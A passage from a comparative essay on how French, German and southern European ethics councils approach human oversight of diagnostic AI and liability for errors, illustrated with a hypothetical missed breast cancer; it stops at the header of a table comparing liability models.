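- The designers must make sure that users can get an explanation of how it works.

Earlier versions of the article were somewhat stricter. *Amendement no 1469* (Berta, 2020), which deputies adopted in June 2020, required a traceable record of what the algorithm did and which data it used. The final article has no such requirement. *Amendement no 1042* (Berta, 2021) still required professionals to make sure that patients knew beforehand, but the final article also omits the word "beforehand".

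The article does not require doctors to look at an image before accepting the software's result, or hospitals to review past cases. It gives patients no right to a decision made without AI, and it sets no penalties or rules on compensation. It covers a general chatbot that a doctor consults only if the chatbot counts as a medical device. The texts implementing the article were still being prepared in November 2026, according to Clubic's *La HAS et la CNIL listent les obligations des cabinets médicaux*.

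CCNE and CNPEN defend the law's omission of the human guarantee as a normal division of labour, in which the memorandum states an ethical principle and the law turns it into practical duties. This defence is generous to the legislators, because the duties they kept concern information and explanation, and telling a woman that software will read her scan does not help catch the software's mistakes.

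### How a human guarantee college works

The part of the guarantee that the law left out is the "human guarantee college". CNPEN, the digital ethics council, described its membership in 2020, in a reply to the European Commission: the people who develop the AI, representatives of health professionals and representatives of patients. The procedure would run roughly as follows:

1. A hospital uses the system in the ordinary way, and a doctor decides on each patient.
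2. Afterwards, the college takes a set of patients' files and compares the software's output with the doctor's decision and with what happened to the patient.
3. The members look for errors that recur, in the software or in how doctors use it.
4. They ask the manufacturer to correct the system, or the hospital to change how it uses it.

Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Lancement du premier label européen de conformité en garantie humaine de l'IA* mentions both the mix of members and the review of files after the event. In Opinion 141, their joint opinion on diagnosis, CCNE and CNPEN do not specify which files a college should review, how many it should review, how often it should meet or what happens when its members disagree.

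Whether a college finds anything depends largely on which files it reviews. In the invented group of 10,000 women, the software clears 8,952, of whom 6 have cancer. If a college drew 100 of the cleared images at random, the chance that at least one came from a woman with cancer would be about 6.5%, so most meetings would review only images of women without cancer. The college would do better to review the earlier images of women who developed cancer within a year or two of a normal result. To limit hindsight bias, a colleague could mix in images of women who stayed well. The college should use the same method for flags that radiologists rejected.

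A college has no legal power under Article L. 4001-3, and its influence depends on who takes part. CCNE and CNPEN point out that developers usually set the balance between missed lesions and false alarms, and that doctors rarely do. A college at least lets doctors and patients debate that balance with developers. When the councils wrote, French rules allowed only systems that stop learning once they are on sale, so the manufacturer had to release a new version to make a correction. A hospital can act faster by adding a second reader for some patients or switching the software off.

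The manufacturer's presence is also a weakness, because the manufacturer knows the system best and has the most to lose if the college finds a fault. Publishing a college's findings would help outsiders judge whether it had been too lenient, but CCNE and CNPEN ask only that negative research results be published.

Paris's public hospital group, AP-HP, and Ethik-IA launched a label for compliance with the human guarantee on 1 February 2023. The label certifies that an organisation follows a procedure but does not show that the procedure prevents harm. Opinion 141 speaks well of the colleges but cites no results from one, and none of its sixteen recommendations calls for them by name. In July 2024 the think tank Terra Nova was still proposing, in *IA et Santé*, to make them general, so they were evidently not yet standard practice. A useful trial would compare how many cancers appear soon after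 a normal result in hospitals with and without a college.

### Too late for the patient

A college discusses a wrong result too late to help the patient, who may by then have had a year of untreated cancer. Supporters can reply that the college supplements the doctor's check at the time, but there would be less need for a college if that check worked reliably.

A better reply is that software errors tend to repeat. If the college finds that the system misses tumours close to the chest wall, the hospital can pull the recent images that the system cleared, have radiologists reread that area and call back women whose tumours are still small. For those women, the review comes in time. The review does much less about a single lapse by a tired radiologist, because it leaves no pattern to find. How often the college meets also matters, since a tumour can grow a good deal between two annual meetings.

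French hospitals already hold multidisciplinary meetings, in which doctors from several specialties discuss a patient before anyone makes a decision. CCNE and CNPEN want doctors to learn to debate AI outputs in these meetings, and want some meetings to include engineers, computer scientists and users of the health system. A hospital could not discuss 10,000 mammograms this way, but it could discuss the few where the radiologist disagrees with a high-confidence result from the software.

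### Opinion 141 and two ways of thinking

The prime minister asked CNPEN for an opinion on AI in diagnosis in a letter of 15 July 2019. CNPEN adopted the joint text on 23 November 2022 and CCNE the next day, both by a unanimous vote of the members present. L'Usine Digitale's *Un rapport souligne l’importance du “contrôle humain” dans l’utilisation de l’IA* reports that the text became public on 10 January 2023. Ethik-IA launched its label three weeks later. Gruson was one of the text's two rapporteurs, and his double role is a reason to want evidence about the colleges from people with no stake in them, though it does not make the arguments worse.

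The councils chose the term "human control" after much hesitation, and they took that hesitation as proof that the concept was not yet firmly established. The phrase sounds stronger in English than what they meant, because the French *contrôle* often means an inspection, such as a ticket check. The councils explain it as human vigilance.

The councils confined the opinion to diagnosis. It covers prognosis, prevention and treatment only where they help to establish a diagnosis. They also excluded population screening, though not strictly, since they describe AI as particularly well suited to large screening campaigns.

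The councils' case for human control starts from a distinction that Bonnet and Atlan drew in a 1980 encyclopaedia chapter on medical computing. A doctor making a diagnosis combines two kinds of thinking. "Global" thinking draws on scientific knowledge, experience, intuition, prudence, discussion with colleagues and attention to what is particular about the case. "Algorithmic" thinking proceeds step by step or by probabilities, and ignores the context. AI greatly extends algorithmic thinking. In the councils' view, many of the ethical problems come more from the difficulty of combining the two than from the limits of either. Doctors may miss what is special about a patient if they rely too heavily on the software, but refusing to use it means giving up information that could be decisive.

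The distinction explains why the councils see no contradiction in praising the software and insisting on a doctor. But the distinction fits current systems less well than those of 1980. A neural network that reads mammograms does not follow steps that anyone could write down, and the way it quickly recognises patterns looks more like a radiologist's intuition. Software is also gaining access to context. Hôpital Foch, near Paris, and about ten other hospitals are testing language models that summarise a patient's record along with recent research, according to Alliancy's *Pour profiter de l’IA, l’hôpital doit apprendre à modifier les outils*. The doctor can still examine the patient and ask her questions, but this is a narrower advantage than having a distinct way of thinking.

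CCNE and CNPEN admit that doctors also make mistakes, but they think people put their own decisions into perspective, whereas a program's answer can become a plain yes or no if nobody reads it critically. They offer no measurements to support this claim about how doctors behave, though they do call for thorough studies of how people and AI work together.

### What the councils ask for

The sixteen recommendations and seven warning points also cover insurance, health apps and the cost of AI. Those that bear on oversight and responsibility would require action from several groups:

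| Who would have to act | What CCNE and CNPEN want |
|---|---|
| Manufacturers | Some degree of explicability; plain statements of performance and limits; a clear account of the trade-off between precision and sensitivity; less bias in data and programming |
| Doctors and hospitals | Human control from the ordering of tests to the interpretation of results; a note of AI use in the medical report; concern for care ahead of cost |
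| Teachers and researchers | Training in AI and its ethics; continued teaching of diagnostic methods that do not use AI; publication of negative results |
| Public authorities | Clinical trials of benefit and risk, as for medicines; a new "digital auxiliary" who explains AI results to patients |

Under the opinion's demanding definition of explicability, users must get a reason that they can understand and that reflects how the system produced its result. Many image-reading programs colour parts of the image to show which areas most influenced the score. A radiologist can easily understand such a picture, but it may be a poor guide to what the network computed, in which case it meets only half of the definition. The opinion's recommendation is less demanding. It encourages developers to provide "a certain level" of explicability and leaves them to choose the level.

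Some AI systems send the images they have marked straight to the hospital's central archive, where other doctors can see them, although no radiologist has confirmed the marks. A surgeon who opens such an image may take the software's label for a colleague's finding, so human control can fail without anyone deciding to give it up. CCNE and CNPEN consider this practice incompatible with human control. They also warn that control, though essential, "will not necessarily remove uncertainties".

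France's national ethics bodies say that doctors can and should ignore the software when necessary, and that AI must not replace medical teams where doctors are scarce. In 2022, France authorised a complete handover of diagnosis to an algorithm only in ophthalmology.

### Proof that patients benefit

CCNE and CNPEN want proof of clinical benefit as well as safety, because doctors can supervise a system perfectly even if it is useless. The European CE mark, which a device needs before sale, shows that the device conforms to the rules and does what its maker claims, but not that it makes patients better off. A mammography program could get the mark by finding more small lesions, even if finding them prolonged nobody's life. The manufacturer designs the demonstration of conformity, and the first outside check comes from a certifying body that is also a private organisation.

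France's Haute Autorité de santé (HAS) assesses the clinical benefit of medical devices, but only those for which the health insurance system may reimburse patients. Most diagnostic AI is sold to hospitals and doctors, so in 2022 HAS assessed almost none of the software that professionals used. The councils raised the possibility of widening its remit and noted that this would need money, but did not include it in their recommendations.

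They did recommend clinical trials on the model of those for medicines. But a trial that follows women until cancers appear takes years, and Jacques Léglise, the director of Hôpital Foch, says that a better tool may reach the market three to six months after a hospital adopts one. By the time the trial ends, the version it tested may no longer be in use. This is a reason to keep checking tools after each update, which a college could do. The first trial is still needed, because without it a hospital does not know whether the original version helped.

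### Liability after a failed directive

The opinion's short section on liability relied on a directive that the European Commission had proposed on 28 September 2022. As the councils described it, if a high-risk system without proper human control harmed a patient, the manufacturer's fault would have been presumed to be the cause unless the manufacturer proved otherwise. This would have removed one of the hardest steps in a claim, and CCNE and CNPEN expected it to push developers and users to set up colleges. But the Commission abandoned the proposal in 2025, which removed the main legal incentive the councils had counted on for colleges.

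The law firm Simon Associés' *Retour sur les Assises Juridiques de la santé* (2023) explains that the French legislature chose not to create a special regime for medical AI, so the ordinary liability rules still apply. Professionals and hospitals are liable for their faults under Article L. 1142-1 of the public health code, and producers can be liable too. The software itself cannot be liable because it is not fully autonomous.

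### Doubts and new rules in 2025 and 2026

A decree of May 2024 replaced CNPEN with a permanent digital ethics council, CCNEN, which began work in September 2025. By then AI was common in French hospitals. In a July 2025 survey by the hospital federation, 65% of the 110 participating public hospitals used it in routine operation (cited in the draft guide to AI in care by HAS and CNIL, 2026).

In the first half of 2026, CCNE ran the national consultation on bioethics that must precede any revision of the law. *États généraux de la bioéthique 2026* (CCNE, 2026) summarises the results. The council's president describes it as a faithful account of the debates, not an official position of the council. On AI, the organisers held 30 regional meetings with 2,151 participants and heard 22 organisations. Participants mostly welcomed AI in health care but refused to let it replace professionals. The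 editors acknowledge that the participants were volunteers and not a representative sample.

Several associations reported that more and more patients were receiving test or scan reports that no professional had reread. If they are right, some French clinics have already moved from using AI to support professionals' decisions to using it as a substitute for them, without any public decision to allow it. CCNEN asked for a clear division of responsibilities between developers or suppliers and doctors. Opinion 141 had only noted that the design of such systems raises questions about the chain of responsibilities. One institution wanted patients to have an effective right to a decision made without AI.

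The editors end the chapter by asking whether human control is "vraiment réaliste" (really realistic) when the technology changes so quickly, and suggest that training and a critical attitude may matter more. This doubt is striking in a document from the council that first endorsed the human guarantee. But training is hardly an alternative to human control, since a critical doctor still needs time and authority to act on the criticism. The chapter does not mention the colleges, which were meant to relieve the individual doctor of some of this burden.

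HAS and CNIL, the data protection authority, adopted the final version of their guide on 18 November 2026. According to Clubic, the professional in charge of the patient must supervise and validate every decision made with an AI tool. Each practice or hospital should list its AI tools and update the list at least once a year, and must keep the results and activity logs under its control. The list is useful because some scanners and laboratory equipment contain AI that users have not been told about and so cannot supervise. The logs would also give a college the files it needs, but the guide places the main duty, validation, on the individual professional.

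Parliament's office for assessing science and technology published a review of the 2021 bioethics law on 1 July 2026, with 82 recommendations, six of them on AI. According to Vidal's *L'IA et les neurotechnologies, deux sujets en plein essor* (2026), the office wants regular checks on whether the medical liability rules still suit the technology. The law's next revision is planned for 2028. Shortly before the consultation report came out, CCNE's representative told a hearing of the Assemblée nationale that an opinion would follow in November 2026, taking positions on some of the subjects to guide parliament.

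### The missed cancer under the French position

Suppose the 56-year-old woman had her mammogram at a French public hospital. Article L. 4001-3 applies to prevention as well as diagnosis, so she should have been told that software would help read the image. The councils would also want her medical report to mention the software.

In Version A, where the software cleared the image and the radiologist agreed, the councils would ask whether the radiologist kept enough distance from the result to judge the image independently. The archive cannot show this, but a college could find out whether the software had cleared similar tumours in other women. If it had, the manufacturer would have a fault to correct and the hospital would have images to read again. The woman would gain an explanation and perhaps some evidence for a claim. The college would not decide whether anyone was negligent, and it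 could not award her money. To get compensation, she would normally have to claim against the hospital, which is liable under French law for the ordinary faults of its staff, or against the manufacturer.

In Version B, the radiologist was entitled to override the flag, and the councils would want to know why. A college that examined rejected flags might discover that radiologists at this hospital dismiss nearly all flags because most are false alarms. With a higher threshold, the software would then produce fewer flags but miss some cancers that it now flags, and patients' representatives would have a say in whether to accept that trade-off. The software's unconfirmed mark may also have stayed in the central archive. CCNE and CNPEN object to storing marks this way, and they are generally right, but here another doctor who opened the image might have seen the mark and asked about it.

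## Germany: tasks may be handed over, the doctor's role may not

The French councils based human control on the difference between two ways of thinking. The German Ethics Council's *Humans and Machines* (2023) starts from a more basic claim, that machines cannot act. It concludes that people may hand tasks over to AI, including parts of a doctor's work, but that AI must not replace doctors completely.

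Wolfgang Schäuble, then president of the federal parliament, asked for the opinion in October 2020, and the Council published it on 20 March 2023. It is about 300 pages long and covers medicine, schools, public administration and online debate. The Council concentrated on philosophy and largely left the law aside.

### Why only people can be responsible

The Council argues that an activity counts as an action only if it is purposive, intentional and controlled, and that only someone who can act in this sense can bear moral responsibility. Machines have no intentions of their own, so in the Council's view they do not act and cannot be responsible for what they cause. If mammography software marks a scan as clear when the woman has cancer, this changes what happens to her, but only the people who trained the software, bought it or relied on it have acted in the Council's sense.

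In *Pressekonferenz anlässlich der Veröffentlichung der Stellungnahme „Mensch und Maschine“*, Alena Buyx (2023), then the Council's chair, gave a plain "no" to the question of whether future machines could act with full intention. Julian Nida-Rümelin, a philosopher and vice-chair, added at the same event that people can neither delegate their responsibility to machines nor share it with them.

The Council holds people responsible for what they intend and for unintended results they could have foreseen, so its account covers negligence. Radiologists who sign reports after only a glance do not intend to miss cancers, but they can foresee that they will miss some. The Council also recognises collective action and institutional responsibility, so a hospital's management can be responsible as well as the radiologist.

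In *Mensch und Maschine* (2023), the Deutscher Ethikrat judges any use of AI by whether it expands or diminishes human authorship (*Autorschaft*). The Council uses the term to mean that people experience themselves and others as the originators of events, which it treats as a basis for autonomy. Authorship involves weighing reasons and acting on them. AI expands a radiologist's authorship if its flags help her find a small tumour, but diminishes it if she becomes unable to read images without them.

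The Council treats responsibility as a relation with five parts: who is responsible, to whom, before whom, for what, and under what norm. The statement "the doctor is responsible" covers only who is responsible. The Council calls for responsibility to be suitably divided among the many people involved, but its medical recommendations include no rule for dividing it.

### Replacing a task and replacing a person

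The Council analyses each use of AI with three terms: expansion, diminishment and replacement. Replacement is how much of a task passes from a person to a machine, while expansion and diminishment describe the effect on what people can do. Replacement can therefore occur together with expansion. For example, a program that searches the medical literature takes over that task almost entirely, and the researcher can do more than before.

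According to the Council, people replace human work deliberately, but they can lose abilities gradually and unintentionally. Automation bias can also lead to a system making the decisions in practice while formally it only supports them. A tool that expands one group's options may reduce another's. Mammography software, for example, may give a patient an earlier diagnosis but leave a trainee radiologist with less practice in reading images unaided.

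Most of the Council's medical examples involve small or moderate replacement, such as software that looks for breast or prostate cancer. With this software, doctors may find tumours earlier, offer more treatments and spend less time on monotonous work. They may also lose skills, or trust the software so much that they neglect their duty of care.

The Council describes psychotherapy as one of the few fields of medicine where AI has in some cases largely or completely replaced professionals, at least *de facto*. Buyx was more cautious when presenting the opinion, and spoke of systems that "at least suggest" such a replacement. These are mostly apps that offer a form of therapy, often for free. The Council worries about their quality, about privacy and about users becoming emotionally attached to them.

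Psychotherapy is an awkward place for replacement to begin, because it seems a clear example of an activity whose purpose requires a personal encounter, and the Council rules out completely replacing people in such activities. Replacement probably begins there because therapy apps are easy to get. A hospital has to buy mammography software and fit it into its work, whereas anyone with a phone can install a therapy app without any institution deciding that a machine should take the therapist's place.

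The Council grants that apps may reach people who would otherwise get therapy too late or not at all. For these people, an app does not replace a therapist. But the Council also reports disagreement about whether wider use of apps will further reduce the number of licensed therapists. If it did, later patients would lose the choice between an app and a therapist.

The Council says that software may simulate empathy but is never a "personal counterpart", though patients do not always notice that something is missing. The Bundesärztekammer's *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Medizin* (2025) cites a study of 100 common questions about lupus, an autoimmune disease. A chatbot's answers were correct slightly more often than doctors' and also came across as more empathetic. Written answers to single questions are very different from months of therapy, so the study does not refute the Council. It does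 suggest that the case for human therapists cannot rest on their sounding more empathetic.

### Designing against blind trust

Three of the Council's nine medical recommendations set out how doctors should work with AI and what patients need:

- Developers should present results in a way that makes the danger of automation bias visible, counteracts it and prompts doctors to check whether the proposed course is plausible (recommendation 3).
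- Clinicians who use AI routinely need to be good at interpreting its results and must check its recommendations carefully. Targeted training should counter deskilling, including the loss of practical, hands-on experience (recommendation 7).
- The more human activity AI replaces, the more explanation and support patients need. AI must not lead to staff cuts or further devalue conversation with patients (recommendation 8).

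The Council does not specify how a design could counter automation bias. German law on lung-cancer screening provides one example, which the Bundesärztekammer cites with approval. Under section 5 of the screening ordinance, the reader must assess the CT scan (a three-dimensional X-ray) first without detection software and then with it. The reader therefore forms a judgement before the software can influence it. This takes longer, and a reader who knows that the software will follow may take less care over the first reading. But it gives hospitals a definite procedure to follow, unlike an appeal to stay critical.

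It is less clear what the "plausibility check" requires. If software recommends a drug, a doctor can compare the recommendation with the patient's allergies, kidney function and other medicines. If software marks a mammogram "clear", the doctor can check the result only by looking at the mammogram. A full reading saves no time, and a quick look may miss what the software missed. The recommendation to check plausibility therefore works best where the doctor has information that the software lacks, and it gives a screening radiologist little guidance.

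For public administration, the Council suggests reversing the duty to give reasons, so that officials would have to justify following a recommendation rather than departing from it. Applied to medicine, this would be the opposite of the New Zealand regulator's advice that doctors should record significant departures from AI recommendations. It would address the danger in Version A of the missed-cancer case, where the radiologist agreed with a wrong all-clear. But the software clears most images, and radiologists who had to justify each agreement would soon paste in a standard sentence. They might also recall healthy women because disagreeing required no written explanation. Requiring reasons for agreeing with a random sample of all-clears would be more practical.

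Training against deskilling also has a drawback, because radiologists keep their skill by reading some patients' images unaided, and those patients go without the software's help. Hospitals can avoid this by training staff on old images with known outcomes, but they still have to give staff time for it. The Council's objection to staff cuts is relevant here, because a department that has used AI to reduce its staff will have little time to spare.

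### Superior software and the doctor's place

Under recommendation 5, an AI application must be available to all relevant patients if careful studies show that it is superior to conventional treatment. In recommendation 9, the Council rejects the complete replacement of doctors, arguing that it would endanger patients' well-being and that even severe staff shortages cannot justify it. The two recommendations may conflict if a superior application works better alone than with a doctor.

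The Council could answer that its fifth recommendation concerns tools and its ninth concerns the doctor's role, which it describes as planning, providing and overseeing treatment. A hospital can let software find tumours while a doctor remains in charge of the patient. This distinction resolves most apparent conflicts between the two recommendations, because an application that proves superior in a trial has usually done so at a single task.

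It could also examine what "superior" means. Suppose radiologists look only at the images the software has flagged in the invented group of 10,000 women. They dismiss 900 of the 994 false alarms, but also 4 of the 54 cancers.

| | Cancers recalled | Healthy women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 54 | 994 |
| Software, then radiologist | 50 | 94 |

The software alone finds more cancers, while the radiologists spare 900 women an unnecessary recall. A trial can provide these numbers, but someone still has to decide how to weigh them. This fits the Council's argument that choosing which statistical errors to minimise is often an ethical decision.

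Neither answer covers software that does better on both counts when no doctor intervenes. The Council would then have to fall back on a general recommendation that every technical process must end with a person who has the power to decide and is able and obliged to take responsibility. Following that rule would leave some patients in worse health. The Council's reason for it, that complex treatment requires a personal counterpart, is persuasive for a patient choosing between operations but, like the Italian argument from the patient's circumstances, much weaker for sorting screening images. The more sensible reading is that the Council forbids replacing the doctor in charge of a patient's care but leaves room for handing over narrow tasks, though its wording about "any technical process" makes this uncertain.

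Staff shortages make the problem harder, because in a district without a specialist the choice may be between software alone and no care. The Council could reply that an exception would remove the pressure to recruit doctors and so make the shortage permanent. This concern is serious, but refusing an exception would leave today's patients without care for the sake of later ones. A time limit on any exception would address part of the concern.

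### The medical association's version

The Bundesärztekammer (German Medical Association) is the joint body of the state medical chambers. Its board adopted a statement on medical AI on 14 January 2025. In May, the association reprinted the statement in *Von ärztlicher Kunst mit Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025), a volume for the annual doctors' assembly in Leipzig. The volume also contains a discussion paper on the next three to five years and a 2021 statement by the association's central ethics committee.

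The ethics committee had already dealt with a problem that the Ethics Council mostly left open, which is how to keep doctors responsible without making them carry everything. It distinguished three levels of responsibility:

| Level | Who | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| Micro | Individual doctors | Learn the system's limits, use it with care, check its recommendations |
| Meso | Hospitals and manufacturers | Choose suitable systems, train staff, maintain and test the software |
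| Macro | Legislators and medical societies | Keep device law up to date, cover AI in treatment guidelines |

Doctors remain responsible for the whole process of diagnosis and treatment, but the committee insisted that they must not individually bear the full burden of introducing and using these systems. The board repeated this in January 2025. Italy's bioethics committee reached a similar view only in 2026, describing responsibility as "relational and distributed". The German scheme is more useful because it assigns duties to each level, although it does not set what share of compensation each would owe.

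The committee also drew a line between assisting with a decision and taking it over. If software crosses that line, doctors may become inattentive or lose control altogether, so they must remain able to supervise the entire process and cannot delegate that supervision. The committee also warned that a prediction can make itself true. For example, software trained on the records of cancer patients predicts that a patient will do badly, so her doctors give up on a cure and offer only palliative care. She dies, which appears to confirm the prediction. A French human guarantee college that compared the software's output with the outcome would count this case as a success, so reviewers also need to ask what the doctors did because of the prediction.

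Under the January statement, doctors are always responsible for diagnosis and treatment and may not cede that responsibility to an AI system. The statement also calls for clear rules on which errors the manufacturer is liable for and which the doctor or the institution is liable for. Its most practical proposal is that studies and the approval process should examine how doctors and software work together. Testing the software alone shows how often it finds a cancer, but not how often a radiologist ignores a correct flag.

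The discussion paper in the May volume concedes more. It draws on interviews with insurers, hospital groups, technology companies and patients' associations, among others, and reports a consensus that AI can replace some parts of doctors' work but not the final decision or the responsibility for it. Insurers and software vendors both said that the doctor's authority over treatment was untouchable. Such assurances are easy to give, and the paper itself points out that both groups are moving into work that doctors do now. The admission that parts of a doctor's work are replaceable is more credible, since it comes from an association with an interest in denying it.

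The paper also describes it as realistic that doctors' duty of care will one day require them to use AI tools that demonstrably improve care. The ethics committee had made a similar point in 2021 about systems that doctors have validated and found reliable in practice. This is the medical profession's counterpart to the Ethics Council's recommendation 5. Such a duty would narrow doctors' freedom to decide, since a radiologist could still reject a particular flag from the software but might no longer be free to work without it. The obstacle is the evidence, as the ethics committee reported in 2021 that very few studies comparing software with people in reading medical images had confirmed their results on outside data.

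### A contested view of machine reason

The Ethics Council's argument depends on the claim that machines have no intentions, which philosophers dispute. Functionalists define a mental state by its role in connecting a system's inputs, its other states and its behaviour. If they are right, a computer could in principle have intentions, as a brain can. The Council replies that some mental states have a felt quality that behaviour does not reveal, and that human reason depends on having a body and living among other people.

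It also uses the Chinese Room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A person in a closed room answers questions in Chinese by following instructions, without understanding a word. The Council concludes that neither the person nor a translation computer knows Chinese, but that those who wrote the instructions do. Functionalists usually answer that the room as a whole, including the instructions, understands Chinese. The Council's conclusion also fits machine learning badly, because nobody wrote the rules a neural network uses to read mammograms, and its programmers may be unable to read mammograms themselves. The network's ability therefore cannot simply be credited to its makers, though this does not prove that the network understands anything.

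The Council holds that even a perfect simulation of human thought would not guarantee a mind, so better software will not refute its argument or settle the dispute. This also means that a patient's results might never reveal the difference between a real judgement and a perfect imitation.

A defender of the Council can reply that its practical advice needs much less philosophy. Whether or not machines can have minds, today's software cannot answer for its errors, so a person must. The medical association's ethics committee argued in roughly this way. It said current systems cannot make decisions because they lack consciousness and do not understand language, but it declined to judge whether later systems might have something like practical reason. It still concluded that doctors cannot delegate oversight.

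This reply defends only part of the Council's position because, as with the Italian argument, the person responsible need not be a doctor. To justify keeping a doctor involved in care, the Council must rely on its other claim, that patients do worse without one. Whether they do is partly a question of fact, and the answer may differ between psychotherapy and reading scans.

### The missed cancer under the German position

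The Council does not apply its five-part formula to a medical error. For the woman whose cancer the hospital missed, it could be filled in like this:

| Who | To whom | Before whom | For what | Under what norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | The woman | Colleagues, the medical chamber, a civil court | The reading and the decision not to recall her | Professional ethics, the standard of care |
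| Hospital management | The woman and the radiologist | The hospital's owners, a civil court | Choice of system, training, time per image | The duty to organise care safely |
| Manufacturer | Patients and hospitals | The device authority, a civil court | Threshold, training data, instructions | Device law, product liability law |
| Certifying body | Patients | The authority that supervises it | The assessment before sale | Device law |

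The software does not appear in the table's first column. The table also shows why people can reach different conclusions about responsibility without contradicting each other. For example, the medical chamber may find that the radiologist broke a professional rule, while a court awards the woman no damages.

In Version A, where the software cleared the image and the radiologist agreed, the design of the display matters under the Council's recommendations, as well as the radiologist's conduct. If the word "clear" appeared before the radiologist had looked at the image, the manufacturer and the hospital had made blind trust easier. If the hospital had adopted the procedure from lung-cancer screening, its records could contain the radiologist's judgement from before the software's result appeared. The woman's lawyer could then see whether the radiologist had missed the lesion unaided, or had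 noticed it and dropped the suspicion after seeing the software's result.

In Version B, the radiologist overrode a correct flag. The Council and the medical association both defend the radiologist's freedom to do so, but they also expect a real check of the software's result. Rejecting a flag out of habit fails to meet that expectation just as much as accepting an all-clear out of habit. If several good trials had shown that the software was better than radiologists at finding this kind of tumour, a competent radiologist would need a stronger reason to overrule it.

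## Portugal, Spain and Italy: the hospital answers first

The Italian, French and German councils all want several parties to share responsibility for errors involving AI, but none gave courts a rule for deciding who should compensate a patient. Portugal's National Council of Ethics for the Life Sciences, the Spanish Bioethics Committee and the Italian Committee for Bioethics proposed one in *Liability in AI-Driven Healthcare*, their joint opinion of 19 May 2026. They want a human professional to make every final decision on diagnosis and treatment, and the hospital to be the first to pay when a patient has a claim.

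### One lecture and three votes

The Portuguese and Spanish councils had worked together since 2012 and were finishing another joint opinion when Stefano Semplici, of the Italian committee, suggested this one. The new opinion takes its title from Inês Godinho's lecture. The Italian committee discussed a first version on 27 April 2026 and approved the final one in an online consultation. The Spanish committee approved it on 11 May and the Portuguese council on 15 May. All three votes were unanimous, although the Italian committee's own opinion on AI, in February, had drawn an abstention and a critical note.

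The councils considered the matter urgent but had little law to build on. WHO/Europe's *Is your doctor's AI safe?* (2025) reports a survey of 50 of the 53 countries in the WHO's European region, of which only 8% had liability standards for AI in health care. The European Commission withdrew its proposed directive on AI liability in October 2025. As of May 2026, neither Portugal nor Spain had a national law on AI. Italy had one, which reserves decisions for doctors but does not set out how liability for an error is divided.

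The joint opinion aims to prevent both a gap in liability and an overload. Duffourc and Gerke (2023), in *The proposed EU Directives for AI liability leave worrying gaps*, explained how a gap can arise. A patient harmed by a "black-box" system, whose reasoning nobody can follow, may be unable to win a case against either the manufacturer or the hospital. This could happen in Version A of the missed-cancer case, where the software cleared the image and the radiologist agreed. The radiologist might show that a competent colleague would also have missed the lesion, and the manufacturer might show that the software missed cancers no more often than stated in its instructions. If both defences succeeded, the woman would receive no compensation.

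European product law already holds manufacturers strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault. Extending strict liability to doctors would be the simplest way to close the gap, but it would create the overload that the councils also want to avoid.

### When careful doctors are expected to use AI

Negligence means falling below the standard of care, so the councils first describe two forms that standard might take. Under **AI integration**, due care includes using AI, either in some services (partial integration) or throughout health care (total integration). Under **AI acceptance**, doctors may use AI but have no duty to. Authorities might accept its use only in certain fields, attach guidelines or simply permit it.

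If due care in screening included AI and the hospital in the worked case had never bought the software, the woman could argue that a competent hospital would have used it and that it might have flagged her tumour. If AI use were merely accepted, she could not argue this and would have to show that the radiologist read the image badly.

| What happened | AI integration | AI acceptance |
|---|---|---|
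| The hospital used no software | Possibly negligent | Not negligent for that reason |
| The radiologist agreed with a wrong all-clear (Version A) | Using the software met one duty, but the radiologist still had to read the image | Using the software was optional, and the radiologist still had to read the image |
| The radiologist overrode a correct flag (Version B) | The radiologist needs a good reason for rejecting evidence that due care required | The radiologist needs a defensible reading, and the flag is one piece of evidence |

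Even in total integration, doctors are not obliged to obey the software. The councils want people to work with AI tools rather than defer to them, and they want the standard of care to include active steps against automation bias, such as training and procedural safeguards. A radiologist who used the software as expected but skimmed the image would therefore still fall short of that standard.

The standard of care also affects whether doctors use AI, as the WHO noted in its 2021 guidance on AI for health, which the UN's telecommunications agency republished as ITU (2022). A doctor who met the standard has a strong, though not absolute, defence after an error. Doctors will therefore avoid AI if the profession regards it as a departure from the standard, and will have to use it if the standard requires it.

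The councils do not choose between integration and acceptance, and some of their recommendations favour each. They want to protect doctors from lawsuits so that the technology spreads, which favours integration. Spain's strategy for AI in its national health service, adopted in September 2025, also aims at widespread use, which could make AI part of the standard of care because courts judge negligence partly by what competent colleagues do. But the councils also want patients to be able to choose alternatives to AI, which is simple under acceptance. Under total integration, a woman who refuses the software is asking for care below the normal standard, and her doctor would need a record that she did so knowingly.

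The opinion also does not settle who would announce that the standard has changed. A case about a missed cancer may reach court years after the mammogram. Judges would then have to decide what a competent hospital was doing at the time, when some hospitals had the software and others did not.

### Reliance, deviance and neutrality

The councils then describe three liability models and the incentive that each gives doctors.

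Under the **reliance** model, a doctor who relies on a trustworthy AI tool is not liable if the tool is wrong. Doctors can then make full use of the tool, even when it contradicts them, but they have less reason to check it.

Under the **deviance** model, doctors are fully liable for every decision, including a decision to trust the software. This gives them a strong reason to check its output, but also a reason to avoid using it or to follow it only when it agrees with them. Its benefit is then lost, because it can prevent a missed cancer only when it disagrees with the radiologist. The councils don't make clear whether a "fully liable" doctor would have to pay damages even after a careful reading. The councils probably don't mean this, since they note that strict liability is an exception in the civil law of all three countries.

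Under the **neutrality** model, a fund or an insurer compensates the patient without anyone having to prove fault. The councils take the idea from the WHO's 2021 guidance, where the WHO argues that algorithms evolve in ways that neither developers nor health-care providers can fully control, and that some countries already compensate vaccine injuries without assigning fault. Developers, or the companies that finance them, would buy insurance or pay into an insurance fund. A separate fund would pay patients whose injuries the insurance did not cover. The WHO recommended only that it examine whether such funds were appropriate and how to finance them.

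Neutrality gives doctors no financial reason to follow or reject the software, but it also gives nobody a financial reason to be careful unless contributions rise with the number of errors. The WHO's argument about evolving algorithms is less persuasive for mammography software that doesn't change between updates.

The terms "reliance" and "deviance" can mislead readers who compare the two texts. The WHO guidance discusses whether liability rules should encourage doctors to rely on AI to confirm their own judgement, or to deviate from that judgement and follow the software when it reaches an unexpected conclusion. In the joint opinion, "deviance" is the model that makes following the software risky.

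The councils regard the models as archetypes and expect countries to combine them according to context and risk. They give two examples of a hybrid. A reliance rule could include a duty of "professional reasonableness", which would require doctors to step in when an output is patently wrong. A deviance rule could recognise that manufacturers and hospitals share responsibility, especially for failures of design or organisation. The councils do not apply the models to a case, but the missed cancer would come out roughly as follows:

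| Model | Version A: AI clears, radiologist agrees | Version B: AI flags, radiologist overrides |
|---|---|---|
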